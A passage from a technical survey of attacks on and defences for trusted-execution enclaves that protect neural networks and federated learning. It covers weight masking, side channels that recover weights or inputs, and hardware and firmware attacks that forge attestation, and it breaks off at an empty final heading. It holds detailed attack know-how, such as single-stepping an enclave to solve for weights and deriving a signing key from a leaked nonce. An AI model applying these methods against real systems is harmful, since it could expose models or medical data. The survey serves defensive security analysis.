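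*SLIP* (2024) splits each weight matrix into a small, sensitive part that stays on secure hardware and a large remainder that an untrusted machine can see. It masks only the data that pass between the two, so that the machine can't work out the missing part from its inputs and outputs. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) sets out the protocol formally for a host that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. Both sides see the model's final output, so the host can still use it to train a copy. The masks also need the usual corrections, which somebody has to compute. If a developer saved time by recombining a few stored masks, the proof would no longer hold, and Saini and colleagues' method might apply.

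*VeriSplit* (2024) masks both data and weights and uses several outside machines to cancel the masks on the weights. This could work for a household device that borrows computing power from machines with different owners. It wouldn't protect a model on a phone, where one person controls everything outside the enclave and so could cancel the masks.

According to a post on zkSecurity's news site, MOSAIC offloads masked multiplications for transformers of around 70 billion parameters, and its security depends on the hardness of LWE and a related problem called LPN. Such masks can have a structure that lets anyone with the key remove them easily, but finding that structure without the key would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. This guarantee is weaker than Slalom's, which needs no such assumption, but much stronger than surviving a list of known attacks. The post reports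 accuracy close to an ordinary model's, though a commenter objects that the evidence is a single coding benchmark, which might not show errors that build up over long answers.

### Masks that nobody has broken yet

*Amulet* isn't among the schemes that the three papers attacked. *Amulet* disguises each layer's weights as

$$Q_{i-1}^{-1}\, W_i\, Q_i,$$

where the $Q_i$ are secret random matrices that can be inverted. Each exposed vector is now a blend of all the originals, so there is no single public vector to match it with. For one square, invertible layer on its own, the exposed matrix could in principle have come from any other invertible matrix of the same size. A whole network gives the attacker more to work with, because neighbouring layers share a secret matrix and the non-linear functions between them need disguises of their own.

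The owner also chooses the model's input and could pick inputs designed to expose the secret matrices. *Amulet* therefore adds a single-use mask to the first layer's input. The enclave must compute a full correction for that mask, but only for one layer, and it can do so before the request arrives.

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, propose a scheme for convolutional networks called ConvShatter. It subtracts a secret mixture of random filters from each real filter $W_i$ and puts the result on the GPU:

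$$B_i = W_i - \sum_k c_k K_k .$$

The GPU also holds the random filters $K_k$ and decoys, with the channels in a secret order. The enclave keeps the coefficients $c_k$ and uses them to add the missing part back to the GPU's results. Zheng and colleagues report that this reduces the best model-stealing attacks to random guessing. In their abstract, they also claim 16% less overhead than comparable schemes, but that figure still has a drafting note about replacing it with the real value.

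There are reasons to doubt that ConvShatter would survive an attack designed for it. The efficient version uses the same coefficients for every filter in a layer, so it subtracts the same thing from all of them, and

$$B_i - B_j = W_i - W_j .$$

An attacker can therefore see the differences between the original filters, obscured only by the shuffled channels and the decoys. The attacker could subtract the average from the exposed filters and from a public model's filters, then match the two sets much as Liu and colleagues did.

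The masks on the data look weak too. In the published algorithms, the setup stage computes the correction for one stored mask, but the inference stage draws a new mask for each input and then subtracts the stored correction. The result is correct only if the mask is the same every time. In that case, an owner who knows the network's input can recover the mask by subtracting the input from its masked version.

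GroupCover, an older scheme, blends weight vectors in groups. Zhou and colleagues didn't attack it, but they point out that it groups vectors by how close they are to each other. Fine-tuned vectors stay close to those of the public model, so an attacker might be able to use the public model to work out which vectors belong together.

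## What can an observer learn from a working enclave?

The attacks on masks use data that the enclave sends out. An attacker who controls the operating system can also observe the enclave by logging which parts of memory it accesses, how long each step takes and whether its encrypted memory changes. This doesn't break the enclave's isolation, and the attacker never reads a protected number directly. The threat models of Yerbabuena, PPFL, and Zhou and colleagues exclude these side channels.

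### Following an enclave one instruction at a time

An SGX enclave is easy to watch because the operating system handles interrupts and maintains the page tables, which the processor uses to find each 4 KB page of memory.

In the controlled-channel attack, which dates from 2015, the operating system marks an enclave's page as missing in the page tables. When the enclave next touches that page, the processor raises a page fault and hands control to the operating system, which records the page, restores it and lets the enclave continue. Repeating this gives a log of the pages the enclave used. The log is coarse because a loop that stays on the same pages causes no new faults, so the attacker can't tell how many times it ran.

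SGX-Step, an open-source tool from 2017, sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave after at most one instruction. The processor also sets a bit in the page table whenever it uses a page, so after each interrupt the operating system can check which pages the last instruction touched. The attacker gets a list of pages and the exact number of instructions the enclave ran on each visit. Researchers have since single-stepped confidential virtual machines, on AMD SEV in 2023 and on Intel TDX in 2024.

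Such a trace can reveal a model's architecture. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, timed the individual instructions of neural networks running in SGX. Each type of layer calls its own functions, and each function has a recognisable pattern of timings. The attack recovered architectures with 97.3% accuracy for networks built with the Darknet library, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. The attacker has to know which version of the library the enclave uses. The leak matters most to a company that designed its own architecture, since one taken from a public model was never much of a secret.

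### Solving for a weight

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used SGX-Step to recover the weights. Their attacker controls the operating system, chooses the model's inputs, and knows the enclave's code and the network's architecture, but doesn't need to see the model's outputs.

The leak is in the activation functions, the non-linear functions that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Many of them, including sigmoid and tanh, compute the exponential $e^x$. The version in Intel's SGX library, `expf`, can finish in 11 different ways, depending on its argument. If the argument is above 88.72168, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the function returns after 17 instructions, fewer than for an ordinary argument. An attacker who counts the instructions can therefore tell whether the argument was above that threshold.

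Suppose the enclave multiplies the attacker's input by a hidden constant $c$ and passes the result to `expf`. The attacker tries different inputs, halving the range each time, until they find the point where the instruction count changes. If that happens at 3.2164, then

$$3.2164\,c = 88.72168, \qquad c \approx 27.5842.$$

A real neuron also adds a bias $b$, so one equation isn't enough. But `expf` has another early exit below about −103.97, where the result is too small to represent. Suppose that a neuron with a single weight $w$ crosses the two thresholds at inputs of 173.44 and −211.94:

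$$173.44\,w + b = 88.72, \qquad -211.94\,w + b = -103.97.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $385.38\,w = 192.69$, so $w = 0.5$ and $b = 2$.

A neuron with $n$ inputs has $n$ weights and a bias, so the attacker needs $n+1$ equations to recover them. For each equation, the attacker fixes all but one of the inputs at small random values and searches over the last. The equations can't all use the same threshold, because zero weights and a bias equal to that threshold would then satisfy them all. Before searching, the attacker makes one input large and repeatedly multiplies it by ten until the neuron overflows or underflows. This reveals the sign of that input's weight and gives a sensible starting point for the search.

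Spielman and colleagues tested the attack on a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. The network ran in SGX on TensorFlow Microlite, a version of TensorFlow for very small devices. Its first layer had 100 neurons with exponential activation functions, for a total of 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The attack recovered all of these weights and biases, and its accuracy depended on the length of the search.

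| Search steps per equation | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.84 | 786 |
| 15 | 0.272 | 156 |
| 20 | 0.0080 | 4.50 |
| 25 | 0.00054 | 0.255 |
| 55 | 0.00042 | 0.147 |

Spielman and colleagues describe the average error after 20 steps as less than 1%. On the same scale, the worst parameter was still off by 450%, and even the longest search left one parameter off by nearly 15%. They suspect rounding problems in neurons with very small weights. Adding three equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28% in a 25-step test. Even a large percentage error in a tiny weight may hardly affect the model's predictions.

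The attack takes 24,000 runs of the network (12 equations for each of 100 neurons, with 20 steps per equation), plus the runs needed to find the signs. This is about 20 runs per parameter. An older black-box method needs about 100 per parameter, and it also needs the model's confidence scores, which a carefully designed enclave doesn't return.

### Which layers an attacker can reach

A second test used a small network with sigmoid activations that multiplies two numbers. The attack recovered the first layer almost exactly, but not the second. For one neuron in the second layer, Spielman and colleagues found 35 equations for five unknowns but couldn't solve them because they didn't know the signs.

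Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can't set their inputs directly. After solving the first layer, the attacker can calculate which inputs to the network would make that layer produce a desired output. But sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, which is usually too small to push a neuron in the next layer as far as the threshold at 88.72. `expf` has six more thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, but they are symmetrical around zero, so the instruction count is the same for an argument and its negative.

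This attack is therefore a problem for designs that enclose the first layers. Yerbabuena depends on keeping its FrontNet secret, and the first layer is the one this attack recovers completely. Yerbabuena's authenticated encryption gives it some protection, because the attack needs chosen inputs. Pixel values also have a limited range, and Spielman and colleagues expect such a limit to rule out the fast search and leave a slower one that recovers only some of the parameters. They tested only fully connected layers, whereas a FrontNet is mainly convolutional.

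Enclosing the last layers may be no safer. In DarkneTZ, the enclave's input comes from the normal world, so an attacker who controls the phone can replace it with any numbers. The first enclosed layer is then as easy to reach as an input layer, however deep it is in the network. If its activation function leaks and the attacker can single-step the enclave, the method should work there too. Splitting the enclosed part into separate blocks would give the attacker several such entry points, instead of the one they have when the whole model is inside.

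### Libraries that leak by default

Intel leaves it to enclave developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. In practice, developers use a standard machine learning library, which relies on mathematical functions that other people wrote for speed. Spielman and colleagues checked several libraries for activation functions whose instructions or memory accesses vary with the input.

| Library | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softmax |
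|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled with the default settings | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch | No leak found | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

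The two results for ReLU in Microlite come from the same source code. With the default settings, the compiler used an instruction that picks the larger of two numbers without a jump. Without optimisation, it produced a jump, and the attacker could tell from a difference of about one instruction whether the neuron's sum was positive. A developer could introduce the leak by changing a compiler setting.

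PyTorch's softmax function turns a model's final scores into probabilities. It is safe when it uses AVX instructions, which process several numbers at once. The library first checks whether the processor supports them. Inside SGX, this check usually goes through the untrusted operating system, which could falsely report that AVX is unavailable and make the enclave run the version that leaks.

### Which updates a client sent

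Federated learning has a similar problem on the server. Clients often save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of their updates, a method called top-$k$ sparsification. Each message lists the positions and values of those entries, and can be 10 to more than 1,000 times smaller than the full update.

Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, showed that a server's enclave leaks information when clients send only some entries of their updates. When clients send complete updates, the enclave adds them up by going through memory from start to finish, in the same order whatever the values are. When a client sends only entries 2 and 7, the enclave goes straight to positions 2 and 7 of the running total. An operator who watches the memory accesses learns those positions, though not the values.

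The positions depend on the client's training data, because pictures of cats and pictures of trucks tend to change different weights. To exploit this, the server takes some public examples of each class, computes their gradients on the current global model and notes the positions of the largest entries. It then compares these positions with the client's. One measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity,

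$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which divides the number of positions that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If a client sent positions {2, 5, 7, 9}, and cats give {2, 5, 7, 8} while trucks give {1, 3, 5, 6}, the scores are 3/5 and 1/7. The client probably has pictures of cats.

In one test, each client had pictures from two of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. When clients sent 1.25% of the entries in their updates, the attack identified the classes with roughly 90% accuracy or better. It almost always succeeded at 0.3% and did poorly at 10%. Heavier compression leaks more because the few entries that remain are the ones most typical of the client's classes. For handwritten digits, the server needed only ten examples of each digit. The attack worked nearly as well when the server could see only which 64-byte block of memory, covering 16 weights, the enclave used.

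The attack recovers class labels rather than pictures, but in a medical study the label may be a diagnosis. PPFL avoids this leak because its clients send every weight in the layer they are training. Adding top-$k$ compression to PPFL to cut its traffic would introduce the leak.

### Adding up updates without revealing positions

An algorithm is oblivious if its memory accesses are the same for all inputs of the same size. The simplest oblivious way to add a value to one position is to read and rewrite every position, changing only the right one. This becomes very slow for large models. Kato and colleagues designed a faster method based on sorting. Suppose a model has three parameters, and clients send 5 for parameter 3, 2 for parameter 1, and 1 for parameter 3. The enclave proceeds as follows:

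1. It adds a zero for every parameter, so that each appears at least once.
2. It sorts the list by parameter number, which gives (1, 2), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 5), (3, 1), (3, 0).
3. It goes through the list once, adding up neighbouring entries for the same parameter. The last entry for each parameter receives the total, and the others become dummies.
4. It sorts again, which moves the dummies to the end. The first three entries are now the totals, 2, 0 and 6.

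An ordinary sorting program would leak information because it moves entries according to their values. This one uses bitonic sort, which compares the same pairs of positions in the same order every time. A conditional-move instruction swaps each pair inside the processor if needed, and the enclave writes both entries back whether or not they were swapped.

On an SGX machine with 96 MB of usable protected memory, adding up sparse updates from 100 clients took a few seconds for a model with about a million parameters, more than ten times faster than with PathORAM, a general method for hiding memory accesses. The faster method sorts a long list, which makes poor use of the processor's cache, and it took 290 seconds with the largest number of clients. Handling the clients in groups of about 100 reduced this to about 10 seconds. The sums are exact, so the model loses no accuracy.

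Kato and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, in which the enclave hides the true accesses among random dummy accesses. This was less efficient than full obliviousness. The number of dummy accesses needed grows with both the size of the model and the number of entries each client sends.

### When encrypted memory repeats itself

Even if a program's memory accesses follow a fixed pattern, an attacker who can read the encrypted memory can learn something about its data. To keep memory fast, AMD's SEV encrypts each 16-byte block in a way that depends only on its contents and its address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext stays the same, so an attacker who can't decrypt it can still see that the value didn't change.

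Researchers first used this ciphertext side channel to steal cryptographic keys, and *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that automatically finds such leaks in cryptographic code. The channel can also leak information about neural networks. Two floating-point results are rarely identical, but ReLU produces many exact zeros, and programs often fill a new block of memory with zeros before using it. When ReLU writes a zero over a zero, the ciphertext doesn't change, and the attacker learns something about which neurons were inactive.

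*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these repetitions to copy models. The trace contains too little information to recover each weight, so the attacker trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The attacker trains it on their own models for other tasks, so that it learns to turn a trace of repeated ciphertexts into a working classifier. It can then build a substitute for the victim model from a trace, without querying the victim.

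The original ImageNet models in the tests were 90 to 95% accurate. For two classes, substitutes for a ResNet reached 77 to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. For ten classes, the attacker needs a trace from at least one run per class. A single set of substitutes reached 68 to 73%, and a vote among 21 sets built from the same traces reached 91 to 94%.

In one test, the enclave held only the attention layers of a vision transformer, which combine information from different parts of a picture, and the remaining layers were public. The substitute for the hidden layers gave 78 to 85% accuracy on ten classes, or 90 to 94% with a vote among 11. This partition helps the attacker because the public layers already perform much of the model's processing.

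The traces may contain less information about the weights than these numbers indicate. A trace depends on both the model and the picture being classified, and the hypernetwork learns to build a classifier that recognises the class of that picture. Some of its success could therefore come from information about the picture. An attacker who wants a working copy may not care about the difference, but it matters for judging whether the enclave leaked the weights or the input.

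An attacker can also use the substitutes as a starting point for other attacks. With suitable pictures, the attacker could train a substitute to match the original's accuracy using a number of queries equal to about 15% of the original training set's size, instead of at least 80% when starting from scratch. Membership inference on the substitutes was right 57 to 66% of the time, compared with 67 to 81% when the attacker had the original weights.

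### Recovering the picture from the ciphertext

The inputs leak too. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns a trace into a rough picture of the input, then uses a generative model to fill in what is missing. The attacker learns how traces relate to pictures by first sending their own pictures to the enclave and recording the traces. They don't need the model's weights or architecture.

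The results measure how often a recovered input was closer to its original than to 99 other inputs from the same class. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The table covers inputs from users of a finished model. Glow is a compiler that turns a network into a standalone program.

| User's input | Attacker's own examples | Compiled with Glow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–9 | Digits 0–9 | 98.3% | 69.3% |
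| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 97.9% | 65.0% |
| Faces | Other people's faces | 87.3% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays with 14 diseases | X-rays without disease | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Videos of six actions | The same actions by other people | 51.5% | 37.2% |

Compiled programs leak more because they use memory more compactly, so they write to the same addresses more often.

These figures come from emulated traces. The tool that records every memory write on AMD hardware didn't work with the current firmware, so Yuan and colleagues logged the writes with ordinary debugging software. *HyperTheft* used the same method for every network except the vision transformer. For vision transformers, both studies used a coarser tool called CipherLeak, which records only the last write to each page. With it, the closest match was correct for about 38% of digits, 26% of X-rays and 50% of faces, which is much lower but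 still far above chance.

The first layers leaked the most about the input. When the attacker recorded only one in 64 memory writes, the model gave 84% of the digits recovered from a shallow layer the same label as the originals, compared with 60% for a deep layer. When the attacker recorded one in 16, the gap narrowed to 93% versus 91%. Yerbabuena still has to enclose its first layers, but keeping the FrontNet's weights secret doesn't help against this attack, which works without them. Authenticated encryption would again hinder the attack, since the attacker has to submit their own pictures.

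How much an observer can learn depends heavily on the hardware. On AMD SEV, a malicious host could read the ciphertext with software alone. Park and colleagues say that a microcode patch can block the original technique, while Yuan and colleagues maintain that the weakness is part of SEV-SNP's design and remained exploitable. Intel TDX returns zeros when outside software tries to read protected memory, and SGX also blocks such reads, so an attacker on either system would need physical access to the memory to read the ciphertext.

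Both papers suggest ways for software to reduce the leak. A program could add a little random noise to each intermediate result before storing it, fill new memory with random values instead of zeros, or keep results in the processor's registers. A compiler can also merge a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, so the program writes to memory less often. TVM, another compiler, already does this, and its merged layers leaked much less than Glow's, although zeros still showed up when TVM rearranged data in memory. Noise should do little harm, because neural networks tolerate small random errors, but the drawbacks of these proposals have not been measured.

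### Side channels on phones

There is much less evidence for phones. None of the eight side-channel attacks on models that Park and colleagues compare targeted TrustZone, the TEE that DarkneTZ and PPFL's clients use. The secure world's operating system manages its own page tables, so a compromised normal world can't make the enclave's pages fault, as a compromised operating system can with SGX. But the two worlds run on the same processor and can share its caches, so timing could still leak some information.

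An attacker might also corrupt a model instead of reading it. In 2017, researchers demonstrated an attack on TrustZone using Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. About ten well-chosen flips can ruin a network's accuracy, but finding the right bits is hard without seeing the weights. In *HyperTheft*, when the attacker knew the architecture, 93 to 99% of the weights that looked critical in a substitute model were also critical in the original.

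PPFL's server, unlike its phones, runs on SGX, where an observer can monitor page faults and single-step the enclave. PPFL does not use the dummy memory accesses that Mo and Haddadi outlined in 2019.

### Closing the leaks

Branch-free code is the most direct defence against attacks like that of Spielman and colleagues. The program does the same work for every input and selects the right result at the end without a conditional jump. Cryptographic libraries have worked this way for years. Most of a neural network is already close to this, because matrix multiplication follows the same steps whatever the numbers are. Developers would mainly have to rewrite the activation functions.

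Removing branches may not slow the code much. Some versions of sigmoid and softmax passed the survey because they use vector instructions, which programmers chose for speed. But some processors take longer to handle certain numbers, such as extremely small ones, so code with no branches can still leak information through timing. Branch-free functions also don't hide the architecture, since convolutional and fully connected layers still perform different computations.

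Another approach is to detect the attack. Single-stepping interrupts an enclave far more often than normal use does, so several systems make the enclave stop when interruptions become suspiciously frequent. Spielman and colleagues warn that a busy machine can set off false alarms. Limiting the number of queries would slow an attack that needs 24,000 runs, but it would do nothing against *HyperTheft*, which can work from a few runs started by ordinary users.

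Intel's 2023 countermeasure, AEX-Notify, notifies an enclave after an interrupt so that it can load the pages it needs next before resuming. The next instructions then run too quickly for the attacker's timer to interrupt after each one. Enclave developers have to switch it on, and only recent processors support it. AEX-Notify prevents the attacker from counting instructions but not from logging page faults, so an activation function that uses different pages for different inputs would still leak information about those inputs.

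## What happens when the hardware or its attestation is broken?

The side channels in the last section leave an enclave's isolation intact. Since October 2025, researchers have broken that isolation on current server processors, first with cheap circuit boards attached to the memory and later with software alone. Other attacks work without breaking the hardware, either by tricking a client into trusting the wrong machine or by making a genuine enclave repeat its work on inputs the attacker chose.

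### Why servers lost replay protection

The early version of SGX detected replayed memory with a tree of verification codes over a version number for every block, and kept the top of the tree inside the chip. The tree took up more memory and slowed access more as the protected area grew, so Intel dropped it from server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that this raised encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP also lack replay protection.

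The remaining encryption is deterministic, which is the weakness *CIPHERSTEAL* exploits. Anyone who can change the memory can also put old data back. Suppose an aggregation program clears a buffer after each round by overwriting it with zeros. If the zeros never reach the memory, the next round starts with the old contents, which decrypt without an error.

TDX stops the host's software from reading ciphertext, and newer AMD chips can do the same with an option called ciphertext hiding. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) shows why AMD's option is useful, with a chosen-plaintext attack on SEV-SNP that uses the hypervisor's ability to move a guest's encrypted pages around in memory. Neither measure stops an attacker who reads the memory bus directly.

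### From $170,000 to $50

A memory interposer is a device placed between the processor and a memory module to record or interfere with memory traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, so the attack seemed feasible only for governments and well-equipped laboratories. Two attacks on DDR4, the older generation of server memory, changed that impression in October 2025.

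WireTap records the traffic passively. It produced forged SGX attestation reports that a client could not tell from genuine ones, and the setup cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Battering RAM costs under $50 and interferes with the traffic. A microcontroller on its board grounds two of the memory's address lines while the machine is running, so two different addresses lead to the same memory cell. The processor checks for such duplicates only at startup. The attacker can then copy ciphertext from one region to another or replay it later. This let the attacker read and write enclave memory in plaintext on SGX and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

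### TEE.fail and the extracted key

Both attacks worked only on DDR4, while TDX and the newest SEV-SNP machines use DDR5. TEE.fail, an attack by Chuang and colleagues, extended passive recording to DDR5. The setup cost under $1,000 and used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack targeted the key that Intel's attestation relies on.

Intel's attestation uses two levels of signing. An enclave called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds a key that belongs to one processor, and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the reports. The attack on the first key goes roughly as follows:

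1. The interposer sees only one memory channel of the 16 or more that Intel requires. The attacker works out which addresses use that channel and changes the operating system so that the enclave's important pages end up there.
2. The attacker clears the processor's caches, which forces the data out to memory, and uses page faults to stop the enclave at the right moments.
3. To sign something, the enclave picks a secret one-time number $k$. It fills a table with precomputed values, then looks up one entry for each small group of bits in $k$. The attacker builds a dictionary of the ciphertexts that correspond to the entries.
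4. Each lookup produces a ciphertext that the attacker can find in the dictionary. Together, the lookups reveal $k$.

The rest is arithmetic. A signature of this type consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$. If $z$ is the hash of the signed message, $d$ the private key and $n$ a public constant, then

$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n, \qquad d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n.$$

Anyone who knows $k$ for a single signature can therefore compute the private key. Chuang and colleagues did this on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing keys and issue reports for any SGX or TDX program on any computer, even one without a TEE.

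Forging the main processor's attestation also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing because, as SecurityWeek explains, the protected GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine on that processor as its trust anchor. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the checks while running a language model's front end without protection.

They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library, running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding. The signing code was constant-time, meaning that its steps don't depend on the secret. The branch-free code that helps against instruction counting is therefore not enough against an attacker who can see the ciphertext.

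### Dropped writes

An interposer that only reads memory traffic can't put old data back, and DDR5's redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's address trick impractical. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found another way to interfere, using a board whose parts cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The board can be installed in minutes and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus down, which made them easier to notice.

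DDRop drops writes to memory. The board causes an error in a write command, so the memory module discards the command and tries to report the error. The board blocks the report, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

The attacker breaks TDX by making writes to the page tables disappear. These tables determine the memory each virtual machine can reach, and TDX encrypts them and lets only trusted firmware change them. When the firmware creates a new table, it first writes empty entries. If those writes disappear, the table keeps the contents the attacker prepared in advance. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in memory, and this worked in every attempt.

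De Meulemeester and colleagues used that access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host copy its memory in plaintext. They then restored the original data to hide the change from the victim. The attacker writes the debug setting without the victim's key, so it decrypts to a random value, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. They also started their own virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. TDX's firmware then signed the false measurement.

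TDX can resist one of the two attacks better than the other. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), reading a victim's memory and toggling debug mode worked only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode adds cryptographic checks, but these don't prevent the false measurement, since that attacker tampers only with their own machine. The false measurement is more worrying for federated learning, because a server's owner doesn't need to break into someone else's virtual machine if they can start a dishonest one that passes for the published aggregation program.

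### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

Two attacks disclosed in November 2026 need no soldering. *Mior* (2026) describes the first, from ETH Zurich, which interferes with SEV-SNP while the server starts. A security processor on AMD's chip fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The attacker reroutes this processor's reads and writes to a device such as a graphics card. The device returns the expected values, so the start-up checks pass even though part of the real table stays uninitialized.

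The hypervisor can then rewrite the table's protections. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack on the same table, shows why this defeats a virtual machine's security. The table protects a page of data about each virtual machine, which holds its debugging setting and the hash used in attestation. In all 1,000 attempts, Mior turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had forbidden it, then read and wrote its memory. Mior also copied a harmless machine's attestation hash into a malicious one.

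SKYFALL, the second attack, only reads data. A processor predicts where data is in its cache from a short hash of the address, and different addresses can have the same hash. *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can pick an address whose hash collides with that of protected data and so sample data that the processor should never release. To bring the data into the cache, the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then, the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state, which it doesn't clear. The attack recovered the contents of registers, including a disk-encryption key. To get the key, the researchers altered the victim's kernel to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could step through the victim's instructions instead.

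AMD treats both Mior and SKYFALL as flaws to fix. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD lists security firmware for Mior and microcode for SKYFALL, both dated August 12. Server makers were to get the accompanying platform firmware in November for SKYFALL and December for Mior, and must then pass it on to their customers. Fixes for embedded chips come later.

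The table compares the six attacks. All of them assume that the attacker already controls the host's operating system or hypervisor.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | Hardware attacked | Forged attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Interposer, about $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Yes |
| Battering RAM | Interposer, under $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Interposer, under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Yes, for SGX and TDX |
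| DDRop | Interposer, $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Yes, on TDX |
| Mior | Control of the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | SEV-SNP on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Yes |
| SKYFALL | Nothing | SEV-SNP on EPYC server chips | Not shown |

An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a client can require patched firmware. For an earlier flaw in the same start-up process, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest version that clients should accept for each family of chips. AMD's signing key depends on both the chip and the firmware version, so old firmware can't pass as new just by reporting a newer version number. This helps only after a flaw is public and a fix exists, and clients that require the new version will reject servers that haven't installed it yet.

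### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A client can also receive a genuine attestation report and still send its data to an attacker. Many systems send the report during the handshake that opens a connection in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, describe relay attacks on this arrangement.

In the simplest version of attestation, the report contains a fresh random number from the client. The attacker accepts the client's connection, forwards the number to a genuine enclave elsewhere, and passes the enclave's report back. The client sees the right program and number in the report, so it encrypts its data with a key the attacker holds.

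Putting the server's public key in the report, as in the SGX sequence described earlier, blocks that attack as long as the private key stays inside the enclave. If the key leaks through a bug, or the operator supplied it from outside, the attacker can complete the handshake while the genuine enclave still provides the reports.

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a tool for checking security protocols, to test seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None tied it to the key that encrypts the client's actual data. That key depends on the whole handshake, but the report is sent before the handshake ends, when the client has not yet authenticated the server. They favour attesting after the handshake and including a value that only the two ends of that connection can compute.

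The CVE, a public record of the flaw, dates from March 2026 and covers Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) listed versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware, with no known exploitation at the time. The problem got wider attention in July, when SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) named Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. In September, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) still listed Private Processing and Contrast as vulnerable. Another company, Privasys, had moved to attestation after the handshake.

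Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because its relay flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while the recent hardware attacks that have been scored reach at most 5.9. This comparison is limited because WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores, and some of the relay attacks need a leaked private key first. Still, a relay attack needs no access to the server's hardware, and better software can prevent it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents one such tool, TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library.

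### What a forged report gives the server's operator

A hospital might help train a diagnostic model through a server whose owner it doesn't trust. Its software checks that the server's attestation report contains the measurement of the published aggregation program, then encrypts the hospital's update with a key agreed with the server. If the report is forged, the server's owner also has that key and can read the update.

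The owner then sees each hospital's update separately, as in federated learning without any enclave, and can use it to reconstruct the hospital's data or infer properties of it. In PPFL, the owner would also learn each layer's starting weights, which the design normally keeps inside the server's enclave. Takagi and Hasegawa's masks would fail as well, because the clients would be sharing their mask keys with the owner. Noise that clients add before uploading would still give some protection, since it doesn't depend on the server.

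Partitioned inference has the same weakness. In Yerbabuena, the customer sends the FrontNet's keys, and users send their pictures, to anything that passes attestation. A developer who releases a model's key only to attested devices would likewise give it to an attacker who can forge attestation, no matter how carefully the developer chose which layers to hide.

An extracted attestation key does more damage than one compromised server, because clients usually check that a signature traces back to Intel and that the measurement is right, but not which processor signed. Someone with one key can therefore impersonate any number of trustworthy servers and share the key with others. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of the leak, but a careful attacker would keep the leak secret. The key doesn't decrypt other machines' memory, so the attacker must first direct clients to an impostor server,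 which is easy for someone who already runs the service. DDRop and Mior are more limited in this respect, since they produce false reports only on a machine the attacker has tampered with.

A system can create a similar weakness by sharing a secret between enclaves. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain on which every validating machine keeps the same master key in an SGX enclave. They extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestation. A federated system that gave all of its server enclaves one decryption key would be just as vulnerable.

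### Rolling back an enclave that works correctly

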